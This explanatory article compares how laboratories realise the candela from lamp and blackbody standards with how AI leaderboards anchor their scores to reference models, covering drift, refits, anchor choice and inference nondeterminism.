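In practice, laboratories realise the candela by starting from the watt and applying the standard table of the eye's sensitivity to different wavelengths, rather than by building the source in the definition. BIPM notes that a laboratory could in principle measure a stable lamp that emits only the specified green light, but that this would be of little use for measuring ordinary lamps.

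A laboratory usually starts with an electrically calibrated radiometer. The best ones now work below about 20 kelvins, where the instrument itself radiates hardly any heat and many other sources of error shrink. The laboratory uses the radiometer to measure how much current a silicon detector produces per watt of light at a series of wavelengths. It then puts a coloured filter in front of the detector so that the combination responds to each wavelength roughly in proportion to V(λ).

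No filter does this perfectly. Makers cement together layers of coloured glass and polish each one to the right thickness, measuring as they go. Cromer and colleagues selected five of their filters from 24 candidates, rejecting those with bubbles, scratches or uneven transmission. They then calculated a correction for the remaining mismatch, which required knowing the lamp's spectrum. With a better filter, an error in that spectrum affects the result less.

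The rest is geometry. Light enters the detector through an aperture of known area, at a known distance from the lamp:

intensity in candelas = lumens through the aperture × distance² / area of the aperture

Suppose the aperture is half a square centimetre and the lamp is 2 metres away. If 0.00125 lumens pass through, the lamp has an intensity of 100 candelas in that direction. The detector has to measure the equivalent of only 1.8 microwatts at the defining frequency. The lamp, usually a tungsten lamp whose light approximates that of a blackbody at about 2,856 kelvins, can then serve as a standard for other laboratories.

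According to *candela (cd)*, from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the laboratory can measure the power of light at particular frequencies with an uncertainty of better than 0.01%, but its uncertainty for the candela is 0.2%, at least twenty times larger. The extra uncertainty comes from the later steps, such as matching the filter, measuring the aperture and aligning the lamp. None of it comes from the eye, because the values in V(λ) are exact by agreement. The 0.2% describes how well the laboratory reproduces the agreed quantity, not how well that quantity predicts what a particular person sees.

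Laboratories can instead calculate the light of a hot blackbody from its temperature, or the light that electrons give off as they circle in a storage ring. The operator can vary the number of electrons in the ring from one to the maximum, which changes the light by a factor of up to a trillion without altering its spectrum. Laboratories can check these methods against each other because they rely on different physics and can go wrong in different ways.

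### How the unit kept its size

The new candle of 1948 was slightly smaller than the international candle it replaced. *Too Many Definitions of Candle* (2013), a post on a mathematics blog, gives the brightness of the platinum blackbody as 58.9 international candles per square centimetre. The committee assigned it 60 new candles, so

1 candela = 58.9 / 60 = 0.982 international candle

1 international candle = 60 / 58.9 = 1.019 candelas

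If the same light went from 58.9 units to 60, the candela is smaller than the international candle, so some conversion tables have the ratio backwards when they make the candela 1.02 international candles. A lamp of 100 international candles became a lamp of about 102 candelas, although the lamp had not changed. This applies to light of about the same colour as freezing platinum. The change could differ for whiter lamps, because the new unit came with an agreed procedure for comparing colours.

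Sixty is a convenient number, and choosing it changed the unit by less than 2%. The change also brought the unit slightly closer to Germany's smaller Hefner candle, though Germany still had to adjust more.

References give the Hefner candle as either 0.90 or 0.92 candela. Its nominal value was 0.90 international candle, and an international candle is 1.019 candelas, so the consistent value is 0.917, or about 0.92 candela. The 0.90 figure may be the older ratio mislabeled in candelas, or it may come from separate comparisons of Hefner lamps with platinum. The two figures differ by about 2%, which is less than the flame itself could vary between a dry day and a humid one, so 0.92 is a good conversion for old records but not a precise one.

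These ratios also show how much of Kcd is inherited. If the conference had kept a different candle and then tied it to the watt in the same way, it would have fixed a different number:

| Unit | Size in candelas | Lumens per watt at the defining frequency |
|---|---|---|
| International candle | 1.019 | 670 |
| Candela | 1 | 683 |
| Hefner candle | 0.917 | 745 |

Any of the three would have worked equally well as a definition. The conference chose 683 because it matched existing lamps. CGPM (1979) accepted the value as accurate enough for daylight measurements and wrote that it "ensures satisfactory continuity".

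The earlier measurements of 676 to 687 lumens per watt show roughly how much the 1979 definition changed laboratories' readings. A laboratory whose lamps implied 687 had to lower its readings by 0.6% to match the new definition, and one whose lamps implied 676 had to raise them by 1.0%. Both corrections were smaller than the 2.4% spread among national units in 1969.

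## How are AI scores tied to reference models today?

Each organisation that evaluates AI models chooses the anchors for its own scale and can change them at will, because no committee sets the units. Epoch AI fixes the scores of two models on its Capabilities Index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, fixes the score of one model on each of its rating scales. Some benchmarks rely on a reference model even more heavily, because they score every other model by comparing it head-to-head with the reference.

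### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) condenses a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, a form of item response theory in which a whole benchmark takes the place of a single question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

As with single questions, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope describes how fast scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points for WeirdML but only about 13 for ARC-AGI.

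Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from benchmark scores alone. It has to estimate them together because a score of 60% is more impressive on a hard benchmark, and it can tell that a benchmark is hard only from capable models doing badly on it. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A score near 0% or 100% shows that a benchmark was far too hard or too easy for the model, but not by how much.

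The fit produces thousands of plausible sets of values rather than a single best one. Epoch AI reports each model's average capability across these sets, with an interval that covers the middle 90%.

These capabilities start out on a raw scale with no natural zero or step. To get the fit to run, Epoch AI sets the average difficulty of the benchmarks to zero and their typical slope to 1. It then converts each set of values to the published scale:

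ECI = 130 + 20 × (raw score − raw score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (raw score of GPT-5 − raw score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, always scores 130, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always scores 150. The temporary zero and step no longer matter, because adding a constant to every raw score, or multiplying every raw score by the same number, leaves the fraction unchanged.

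*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, anchors its scale to a benchmark rather than a model. It gives WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which sets the scale's zero point and the size of its unit. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the paper puts GPT-5 at 2.65, but acknowledges that this number is not very informative by itself. It suggests expressing capabilities in jumps between two familiar models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, because people probably know models better than benchmarks.

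The public index defines one such jump, the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, as 20 points. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose the two models' scores to give convenient numbers and may revisit them.

### When an anchor's raw score moves

Epoch AI periodically updates its data and refits everything. In an example with invented numbers, the first fit gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a raw score of 1.8 and GPT-5 a raw score of 2.6. New benchmark results then raise GPT-5's raw score to 2.65 and change nothing else.

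| | Raw score, first fit | ECI | Raw score, refit | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.80 | 130 | 1.80 | 130 |
| Model between the anchors | 2.20 | 140 | 2.20 | 139.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.60 | 150 | 2.65 | 150 |
| Newer model | 3.00 | 160 | 3.00 | 158.2 |
| Much newer model | 3.60 | 175 | 3.60 | 172.4 |

In the first fit, the 20 points between the anchors cover 0.8 raw units, so one unit is worth 25 points. After the refit, they cover 0.85 units, so one unit is worth about 23.5 points. The only new information is about GPT-5, but its score is fixed because it is an anchor, so the scores of the non-anchor models change instead.

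The newer model drops from 160 to about 158, although neither it nor its results changed. Someone who sees only the published scores can't tell whether Epoch AI learned something about that model or about GPT-5. All distances from Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrink by 6%, so the effect is largest for the most capable models, which usually get the most attention. A trend of 10 points a year would become 9.4 points a year.

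Anchoring a scale to a model also requires specifying the model's version. Anthropic released versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and October 2024, and Ho and colleagues estimated the two versions' raw scores at 1.81 and 1.97. If the June version is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, the original GPT-4, with a raw score of 1.60, gets 125. It gets 119 if the October version is set at 130 instead. Epoch AI doesn't give a date for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchor when it describes the method.

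### Why the two anchors have no uncertainty

In a table of leading models, Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 at 147.06, with an interval from 145.34 to 148.51, and GPT-5 at exactly 150.00, with no interval. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch AI converts each plausible set of raw values separately, setting GPT-5 to 150 each time. The missing interval doesn't mean that Epoch AI knows GPT-5's capability better than o3's.

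The two fits in the table above can also serve as two of these plausible sets. GPT-5's raw score is 2.60 in one and 2.65 in the other, and the formula converts both to 150. The newer model's raw score is 3.00 in both, but its converted score is 160 with one set and 158.2 with the other. Uncertainty about GPT-5's raw score therefore widens the newer model's interval, while GPT-5 itself has no interval. Similarly, the prototype kilogram's mass had no uncertainty in kilograms while it defined the unit.

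An ECI interval therefore describes a model's position relative to the anchors. GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more computation, scores 150.29, but its interval starts at 148.88. Although GPT-5's score of 150.00 looks exact, the data do not clearly place GPT-5 Pro above GPT-5.

### Bradley-Terry ratings

Arena, a website that began as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a request, two unnamed models respond, and the visitor picks the better response. A Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a positive number, its strength, such that

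chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + constant

Combining the two lines gives the chess rule for rating gaps. The votes cannot determine the constant, but the 400 in the rule sets the size of a point, so a rating scale needs only one anchor. The ECI needs two because no general rule like the chess one sets the size of an ECI point. Ten ECI points correspond to different changes in performance on WeirdML and ARC-AGI.

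A computer fits the ratings by searching for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. With hundreds of models, no set of ratings reproduces every win rate exactly, so the fitted ratings are a compromise among them.

Arena first used the Elo method from chess, which adjusts both competitors' ratings after every match. LMSYS, the research group that launched the site, announced the switch to Bradley-Terry in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because they improve and decline, but a model that stays the same should get the same rating whatever order the votes arrived in. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) explains that shuffling or reversing the matches leaves a Bradley-Terry ranking mostly unchanged because the method uses all of them at once.

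Software settings still have a small effect on scores. In 2024 eduagarcia reported, in *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, that the official ratings differed slightly from those that Arena's public code produced. A maintainer found that the data were identical but the calculation had stopped a little early. From 511,252 votes, Claude 3 Opus got 1254.64 with the looser stopping rule and 1254.40 with a tighter one. The difference has no practical importance, but few readers would think of the stopping rule as part of the measurement.

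### Where Arena's zero comes from

Tying a rating scale to a reference model takes one line of code. A leaderboard script on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, fits all the ratings, then adds the same number to each so that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gets 1000. Older versions of Arena's code probably did the same with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, set to 1114.

The current arrangement is less clear. LMArena (now Arena) published a package, Arena-Rank, and said it powers all the site's leaderboards, but the announcement names no anchor model. In an article on an extension of its method, Arena says it normally multiplies the fitted values by 400 and adds 1000, a step it calls "purely cosmetic".

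Adding 1000 to every rating fixes the scale only if something has already fixed the zero. If the calculation starts with every model at zero, each vote typically raises the winner's rating by as much as it lowers the loser's, so the average stays at zero. Adding 1000 then makes 1000 the average rating of all the models on the list, and including new strong models lowers the other models' ratings.

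Published numbers suggest that the website uses a different zero. In the example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124 and o3 has 1079. On a leaderboard from late 2025, LMArena listed them at 1464 and 1445. The two lists use different votes and possibly different statistical adjustments, so the gap between the models need not be the same. But both ratings are about 350 points higher on the website, which looks more like a different starting point than a difference in how well the models did.

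"Purely cosmetic" is accurate for predicting which model wins, but less accurate for comparing a rating of 1464 with one from a year earlier. That comparison is sound only if the scale's zero point has not moved, and Arena documents the gaps between ratings much better than it documents the zero point.

### Artificial Analysis and its pinned models

Artificial Analysis does state its anchors. In its GDPval-AA v2.1, it fixes the score of the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run at its "max" setting, at 1600. The test uses 220 work tasks that OpenAI published, from 44 occupations. One task is to draw a stage plan for a touring band. An AI judge sees the files that two models produced, without the models' names, and picks the better set. Artificial Analysis draws the judge for each match from a panel of three, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

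AA-Briefcase v1.1, which has 91 tasks from simulated office projects, anchors its ratings by setting OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000. Each rating combines results from a checklist of requirements with judges' comparisons of analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis converts the checklist results into artificial matches to put them on the same scale as the comparisons.

Ratings from the two scales look alike but are not comparable. Artificial Analysis rates Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1838 points in its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* and 1811 in its *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. By the chess rule, the model should beat the GDPval-AA anchor 80% of the time and the Briefcase anchor 99% of the time.

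An anchor rated far below the leading models is of little direct use for measuring them. When one side wins 99 matches in 100, a few hundred more matches hardly improve the estimate of the gap. The 811-point gap between Sonnet 5.5 and the Briefcase anchor therefore has to be estimated mostly from comparisons with models in between. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis favours matches between models with similar ratings because they are the most informative. Photometrists likewise needed intermediate lamps to compare modern lamps with freezing platinum.

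This anchor's name also needs a date, because DeepSeek released an updated V4.1 Flash in October 2026. Artificial Analysis rates the update at 1746, so it should beat the pinned version about 70% of the time. A laboratory that downloaded the update and set it to 1600 would get scores 146 points lower.

### How the anchors have changed

GDPval-AA has had several anchors in less than a year. The first was probably an AI model. A July 2026 table in systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* lists GPT-5 at medium effort at exactly 1000 points on the original scale, which suggests that it was the anchor but could be a coincidence. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a second version with human performance set at 1000. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored both GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase to make ratings more stable as new models arrived, but did not name the new anchors in the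 announcement.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 at its highest effort 1785 points in April and 1531 in June, on a new scale with a different anchor. The change of anchor accounts for only part of the difference, because Artificial Analysis had also replaced a single judge with a panel and raised the number of steps a model could take from 100 to 250.

Version 2.1 changed the size of the step as well as the zero. It uses a Crowd-BT model, which allows for judges who sometimes pick the worse answer. In its usual form,

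chance that the judge picks A = q × P + (1 − q) × (1 − P)

where P is the chance that A's answer is really better and q is how often the judge is right. The judge in the earlier example, who decides one match in five by coin toss, is right 90% of the time. Plain Bradley-Terry shrinks the gap to 68 points, while a model that knows q is 0.9 recovers the full 85. Artificial Analysis estimates q from past judgements and reports that the ratings shifted but the order stayed largely the same. Pinning one model could not have kept the gaps constant through this change, because an anchor fixes only the zero.

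### Freezing a model's score

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. AA-Briefcase counts for 15% of it. Ratings can move whenever new models join, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index, and converts it:

value in the index = (rating − 500) / 2000, kept between 0 and 1

A frozen rating of 1800 becomes 0.65 and contributes 9.75 of a possible 15 points, while the anchor's rating of 1000 becomes 0.25 and contributes 3.75. According to systems-analysis.ru, the same procedure applied to GDPval-AA v2 when it was part of the index.

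The live leaderboard keeps changing after the freeze. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of models with their index values, warns that an average calculated from the published ratings can therefore differ from the official total.

Freezing keeps a model's past result stable, but it makes results from different dates slightly inconsistent. Suppose a model joins in October with a rating of 1700, and by December new matches have lowered all ratings in that range by 40 points. An equally good model that joins in December gets 1660. The live leaderboard shows the two as equal, while the index permanently puts the older one 0.3 points ahead. This error is small but would grow if ratings kept moving in one direction. The national laboratories were in a similar position in 1969, when they compared candelas they had realised many years apart.

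Artificial Analysis also reserves the right to update the reference values as models improve, so the conversion is fixed only for now.

### Competing against a fixed opponent

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two automatic benchmarks for chat models, score each model by its win rate against a fixed opponent rather than on a fitted scale. Each benchmark has a fixed list of requests and the opponent's stored answers to them. A judge model compares each new answer with the opponent's, and the score is the percentage of wins, with a tie usually counting as half. The opponent would score 50% against itself under this rule, which makes it the reference point for every other score.

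Comparing a new model with stored answers takes little computation, because the new model answers each request only once and nobody has to rerun the others. The resulting score also doesn't change when other models are added, whereas a Bradley-Terry rating from a growing pool of models can. As long as the requests, the stored answers and the judge stay the same, a win rate from last year should be reproducible today, apart from random variation.

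The weakness is range. A win rate converts into a rating gap as follows:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / (1 − win rate))

Raising a win rate from 50% to 51% adds 7 points to the estimated gap between two models, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 122. Near the top, a few judgements can greatly change the estimate, so the benchmark no longer separates good models from very good ones. Its makers then need a stronger reference model. AlpacaEval replaced text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, with GPT-4 Turbo, and Arena-Hard moved from an early GPT-4 to o3-mini for most of its requests.

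Replacing a fixed opponent can change the order of the models as well as their scores, because the opponent takes part in every comparison and its particular strengths and weaknesses affect the result. When Artificial Analysis instead pins a different model on an existing set of matches, every rating moves by the same amount and the order stays the same.

Suppose a benchmark is half coding requests and half writing requests. Against opponent P, model X wins 80% of the coding requests and 50% of the writing requests, while model Y wins 60% of both. Opponent Q writes as well as P but codes so much worse that each model's odds of winning a coding request are nine times as high against Q.

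| | Win rate against P | Win rate against Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 65% | 74% |
| Model Y | 60% | 77% |

X ranks above Y when the opponent is P, but below Y when the opponent is Q. Both models win nearly all the coding requests against Q, so X's advantage in coding almost disappears and the writing requests determine the order. Neither model has changed, and adding a constant to both scores would not restore the original ranking.

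## Does a reference model drift, and how does it differ from a standard lamp?

A developer can change a reference model even if the model's score is fixed. The voters, judges and calculations used to compare other models with it can also change. All of these changes have happened on public scales since 2023. They are easy to confuse because each appears on a leaderboard as a change in score.

### When the model behind a name changes

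People use most leading AI models through the developer's service, and the developer can replace the model without renaming the service. OpenAI's GPT-4 service switched automatically from a March version to a June version on 27 June 2023. Arena used that service and at first counted votes for both versions under one name. When LMSYS later separated them, the March version had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152. Under the chess rule, that gap means voters should prefer the March version about 57% of the time.

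LMSYS offered three possible explanations. Arena's visitors might have changed what they asked or how they voted after June. The March version had left the site before newer models joined, so the two versions had faced different opponents. Or people might really have preferred the March version. To find out, LMSYS brought the March version back and matched it directly against the June one. After about 1,000 new votes it was still doing well, which makes a real preference the most likely explanation. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses benchmarks instead of votes, also rates the March version higher, at 126.2 against 121.9, although the two intervals overlap.

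GPT-4's lower rating reflected a change in the model itself, not drift in the scale. If Arena had used GPT-4 as its anchor, pinned at 1200, and recalculated everything from votes cast after the switch, every other model's rating would have drifted up by 49 points without the model improving. The size of such a shift is hard to predict. After a similar update, the new version of GPT-3.5 Turbo rated only 6 points higher than the old one.

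LMSYS responded by naming dated versions where it could, but a dated name doesn't guarantee that the service behind it stays the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned in 2026 after a temporary suspension tied to US export controls. According to AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, it now has stricter filters, and a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, reportedly answers some of the requests they catch. On one benchmark its score was about 10 points lower than in June. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that on 12 July the site recalculated Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards, using votes cast on or after 1 July. Arena gave no reason, but the change in the service is a likely one.

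The company that runs a model can matter too. Arena lists the image model Seedream 4 under two names, one for its developer's service and one for another company's, and gives differences in hosting as the reason.

### Refits that move old scores

A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index can change even if the model stays the same. The table compares three sets of published scores. The earliest set, from about the time the index launched in autumn 2025, comes from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The December scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the latest come from the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026.

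| | Autumn 2025 | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 91.4 | 96.0 |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 113.6 | 113.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 146.8 | 147.1 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 147.4 | 146.9 |

LLaMA-7B is a small model that Meta released in 2023. Its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, have not changed since. Its score still fell by almost 5 points and then recovered.

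New results and benchmarks arrived between these fits, including seven benchmarks that joined the index in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The December fit also included models from before 2023, which the regular index leaves out.

The upper anchor also changed slightly, from GPT-5 at medium effort at launch to GPT-5 at high effort in the December data. In the autumn fit, the high-effort version scored 149.63. Setting that score to 150 stretches every distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a factor of 20/19.63, or about 2%, and moves o3 from 144.25 to 144.52. That is roughly a tenth of o3's 2.5-point rise by December. The rest came from the data and the other changes to the fit.

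These shifts are modest, since each value in the table lies within the uncertainty interval that Epoch AI published for that model in December. Adding the older models hardly changed the ranking either. The largest move was from 97th place to 102nd, and apart from the two largest, no move exceeded one place. But a small shift can still matter for measuring trends. The leading models have recently gained 14 points a year, so 2.5 points is about two months of progress. A small shift can also change which model is ahead. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in December 2025, but by the following September GPT-5.2 led by a quarter of a point.

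The scores of models far from the anchors can change much more. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, one of the weakest models on the list, rose from 51.7 in December to 62.9 in September. GPT-4's score, which is close to the lower anchor, changed by half a point over the whole period.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a "rough plan" to keep the two anchors at 130 and 150 as benchmarks are added. In the index's current documentation, Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift slightly even if its data have not changed. Better estimates are a good reason to revise a score, but a 2025 chart and a 2026 table can then report numbers from different fits under the same index name and anchor values.

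### Different voters, requests and judges

Arena's ratings depend on who visits the site and what they ask. In March 2026, Arena began an experiment that turned 10% of single-model chat sessions into comparisons between two models picked at random. Since 12 May these votes have counted towards the leaderboards, and Arena said it would gradually add the votes it had collected since March.

The extra votes make each rating more precise. They also come from a different mix of requests, with longer and harder questions, more programming, and an earlier conversation for the models to continue. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry calculation to estimate the bias and keep it out of the ratings.

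That correction doesn't remove the effect of a change in requests, because a harder question is not a bias. Suppose a model beats the anchor on 60% of easy requests and 75% of hard ones. If hard requests make up 30% of the total, the model wins 64.5% of its matches and rates 104 points above the anchor. If their share rises to 40%, it wins 66% and rates 115 points above, even though the model, the anchor and the voters' taste haven't changed.

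The voters can also change. Arena's video comparisons used to run on Discord, a chat platform, where community members could vote on videos that someone else had requested. After moving the comparisons to its own site, Arena let only the person who wrote the request vote. Some changes also affect old results. In October 2025, Arena tightened its definition of a programming request and applied the new rule to votes it already had.

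Automatic judges can change suddenly. One of Arena's newer leaderboards scores how well AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, use a computer's command line. Until October 2026, Arena used simple rules to decide whether a command had failed because of the agent's mistake. The rules sometimes counted an empty search as a failure or missed a real error. Arena replaced them with a judge model, and at the same time changed the score from how quickly an agent recovers after a failure to how often it fails. It announced that "many models have shifted". The new score is probably better, since the old one gave no credit to an agent that made no mistakes. But because Arena made both changes at once, readers can't tell from the published scores how much of the shift came from the judge.

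### The strongest model makes the worst anchor

An anchor can stay exactly the same and still become less useful for ranking models. The most thorough evidence comes from Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They took 22 models and the 750 requests of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that scores each model against a fixed opponent. They had five judge models compare the answers of every pair of models on every request, 866,250 comparisons in all, and built a full ranking for each judge. They then ranked the 22 models again using only the comparisons that involved a single anchor model, and repeated this with each model as the anchor.

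Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 when the rankings agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau ranged from 0.957 for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model from Google, down to 0.818 for OpenAI's o3. Since 22 models form 231 pairs, these values correspond to about 5 pairs in the wrong order for Gemma and about 21 for o3.

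o3 was the strongest of the 22 models and the worst anchor. Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom of the ranking, was the next worst at 0.827. The models in the middle did best, and the pattern was similar with the other judges and on AlpacaEval's requests. This matters because benchmark makers often pick a leading model as the opponent.

With o3 as the anchor, all the other models lost on about 500 of the 750 requests, and those requests don't show which of the others is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a request informative for two models if they get different verdicts against the anchor. Averaged over all pairs, 45% of requests were informative with o3 as the anchor. With o3 Mini, the best anchor on this measure, 61% were, which still leaves about two requests in five uninformative.

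They also calculated how many requests a benchmark needs to tell two models apart. The table assumes a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The left column shows how often the better model wins when the two get different verdicts.

| Better model ahead | Informative requests needed | Total with o3 Mini as anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
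|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard's 750 requests are enough to detect a 60% edge with either anchor, but not a 55% edge. Counting how clearly each answer won or lost, instead of only which side won, slightly lowers the number of requests needed for a 55% edge, from 1,143 to 930 at an average anchor's rate of informative requests. The true number may be higher, because the calculation uses an average over all pairs of models, and closely matched models probably get the same verdict more often than the average pair.

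A high tau in this experiment means that an anchor reproduces the judge's full ranking, which may differ from how people would rank the models. DeepSeek-V3's full ranking scored only 0.495 against Arena's ranking from human votes. Rankings from single anchors averaged 0.480, and o3 was again the worst anchor, at 0.324. The choice of judge mattered about as much as the choice of anchor. Although the five judges read the same answers, agreement between their full rankings and the human ranking ranged from 0.333 to 0.514.

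Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor "cannot be static", because a model is mediocre only relative to the models around it. o3 was too strong to be a good anchor for their 22 models, but in September 2026 it was 15 points below the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among that year's models it would have been a middling or weak anchor, although o3 itself had not changed. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that since GPT-4 lost first place on the index in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and a model has typically kept it for about seven weeks.

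### Wear, copies and ownership

In some ways a model is a much better artefact than a lamp. A filament lamp ages as it burns, but a model's weights don't change with use. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly and confirm the copy with a checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file that will almost certainly differ if even one digit has changed. The keepers of the metal kilogram had no such record to check their cylinders against.

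A national laboratory owned its standard lamps and could light them whenever it wished, but running a reference model requires its weights, which for most leading models stay with the companies that trained them. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its own service in October 2025. Epoch AI can still set that model's score to 130, because the calculation needs only its recorded results. But if nobody outside Anthropic can run the model, it will have no results on newer benchmarks, and the gap between its score and those of the latest models will depend on a growing chain of other models and old tests.

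A laboratory that lost a Hefner lamp could build another from the specification. But retraining a model from its recipe gives a different model, because training starts from random numbers and usually takes its examples in random order. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen repeated the last stage of training BERT, an early language model, 100 times with the same data and different random choices. On the standard test, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On a simple case that the test did not cover well, recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66%. A retrained reference model could therefore match the original on the benchmark its makers checked but differ greatly on another.

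### The same weights can give different answers

Even an unchanged model file does not always give the same output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs of a benchmark give slightly different scores. Evaluators can average several runs, much as a photometrist repeats a reading.

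They can also remove the random choice by always taking the most probable token. In principle, the same request should then get the same answer every time. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent an open model from the Qwen family the same request, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

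The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which it adds the numbers. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and everything after that point may differ. Horace He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order. All 1,000 answers were then identical, though the software ran more slowly.

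The effect on scores can be large for models that reason at length before they answer, because a long answer has more places to diverge. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran a small DeepSeek reasoning model without random choices and changed only the type and number of processors and the batch size. Its accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Calculating with more digits removed most of the variation.

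A standard lamp had a similar weakness, since its brightness depended on the current through it. Laboratories dealt with that by stating the current along with the lamp's brightness. For a model, they would have to state the processors, software versions, numerical precision and the way the software picks tokens. Averaging many runs on one machine won't reveal an error caused by that machine.

### Measuring something much brighter than the standard

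A photometrist can use a faint standard to measure a very bright lamp by moving the lamp further away. AI evaluators have no agreed way to weaken a model by a known factor, so an old reference model becomes hard to compare directly with much stronger new models.

Suppose the anchor scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, like the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. A model 14 ECI points stronger, about a year ahead at the recent pace, should score 95%, and a model two years ahead should score 99.7%. On 200 questions, the first model would make about ten mistakes and the second usually one or none, so a few ambiguous questions could hide a year's progress. A test hard enough to separate these two models would be much too hard for the anchor. The ECI gets around this by linking easy and hard benchmarks through the models in between, but a benchmark with one fixed opponent has no such link.

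Lamps and models also differ in what happens when their makers optimise for the measurement. Low-pressure sodium street lamps produce many lumens per watt by concentrating their light at a yellow wavelength that V(λ) weights highly, though colours are very hard to tell apart under them. Those lumens are still real, because a lumen is by definition power weighted by V(λ). A benchmark score, however, is only a sign of some wider ability, and training can raise the score without raising the ability. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that its index overestimates some models as a result.

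Keeping the anchor fixed doesn't prevent this, and may make it more visible. Suppose developers begin training on material that resembles a benchmark's questions, and every new model gains 8 percentage points on that benchmark without improving at anything else. The anchor gains nothing because it finished training earlier, so the new models all move further ahead of it and the scale shows progress that didn't happen.

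### An open-weight anchor with a frozen setup

The builder of a scale can avoid much of this drift by choosing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The builder publishes a checksum for the weights file, publishes the harness (the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and collects its answers), and fixes the prompts, numerical precision and software versions. No company can then withdraw or replace the reference model, and any laboratory can confirm that it is running the right one.

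The judge can also be an open-weight model on the same terms. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment suggests this is practical, since all five judges were open-weight, as was Gemma 3 27B, the anchor that came closest to the full ranking. The experiment included no commercial judges, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a builder would lose by avoiding them.

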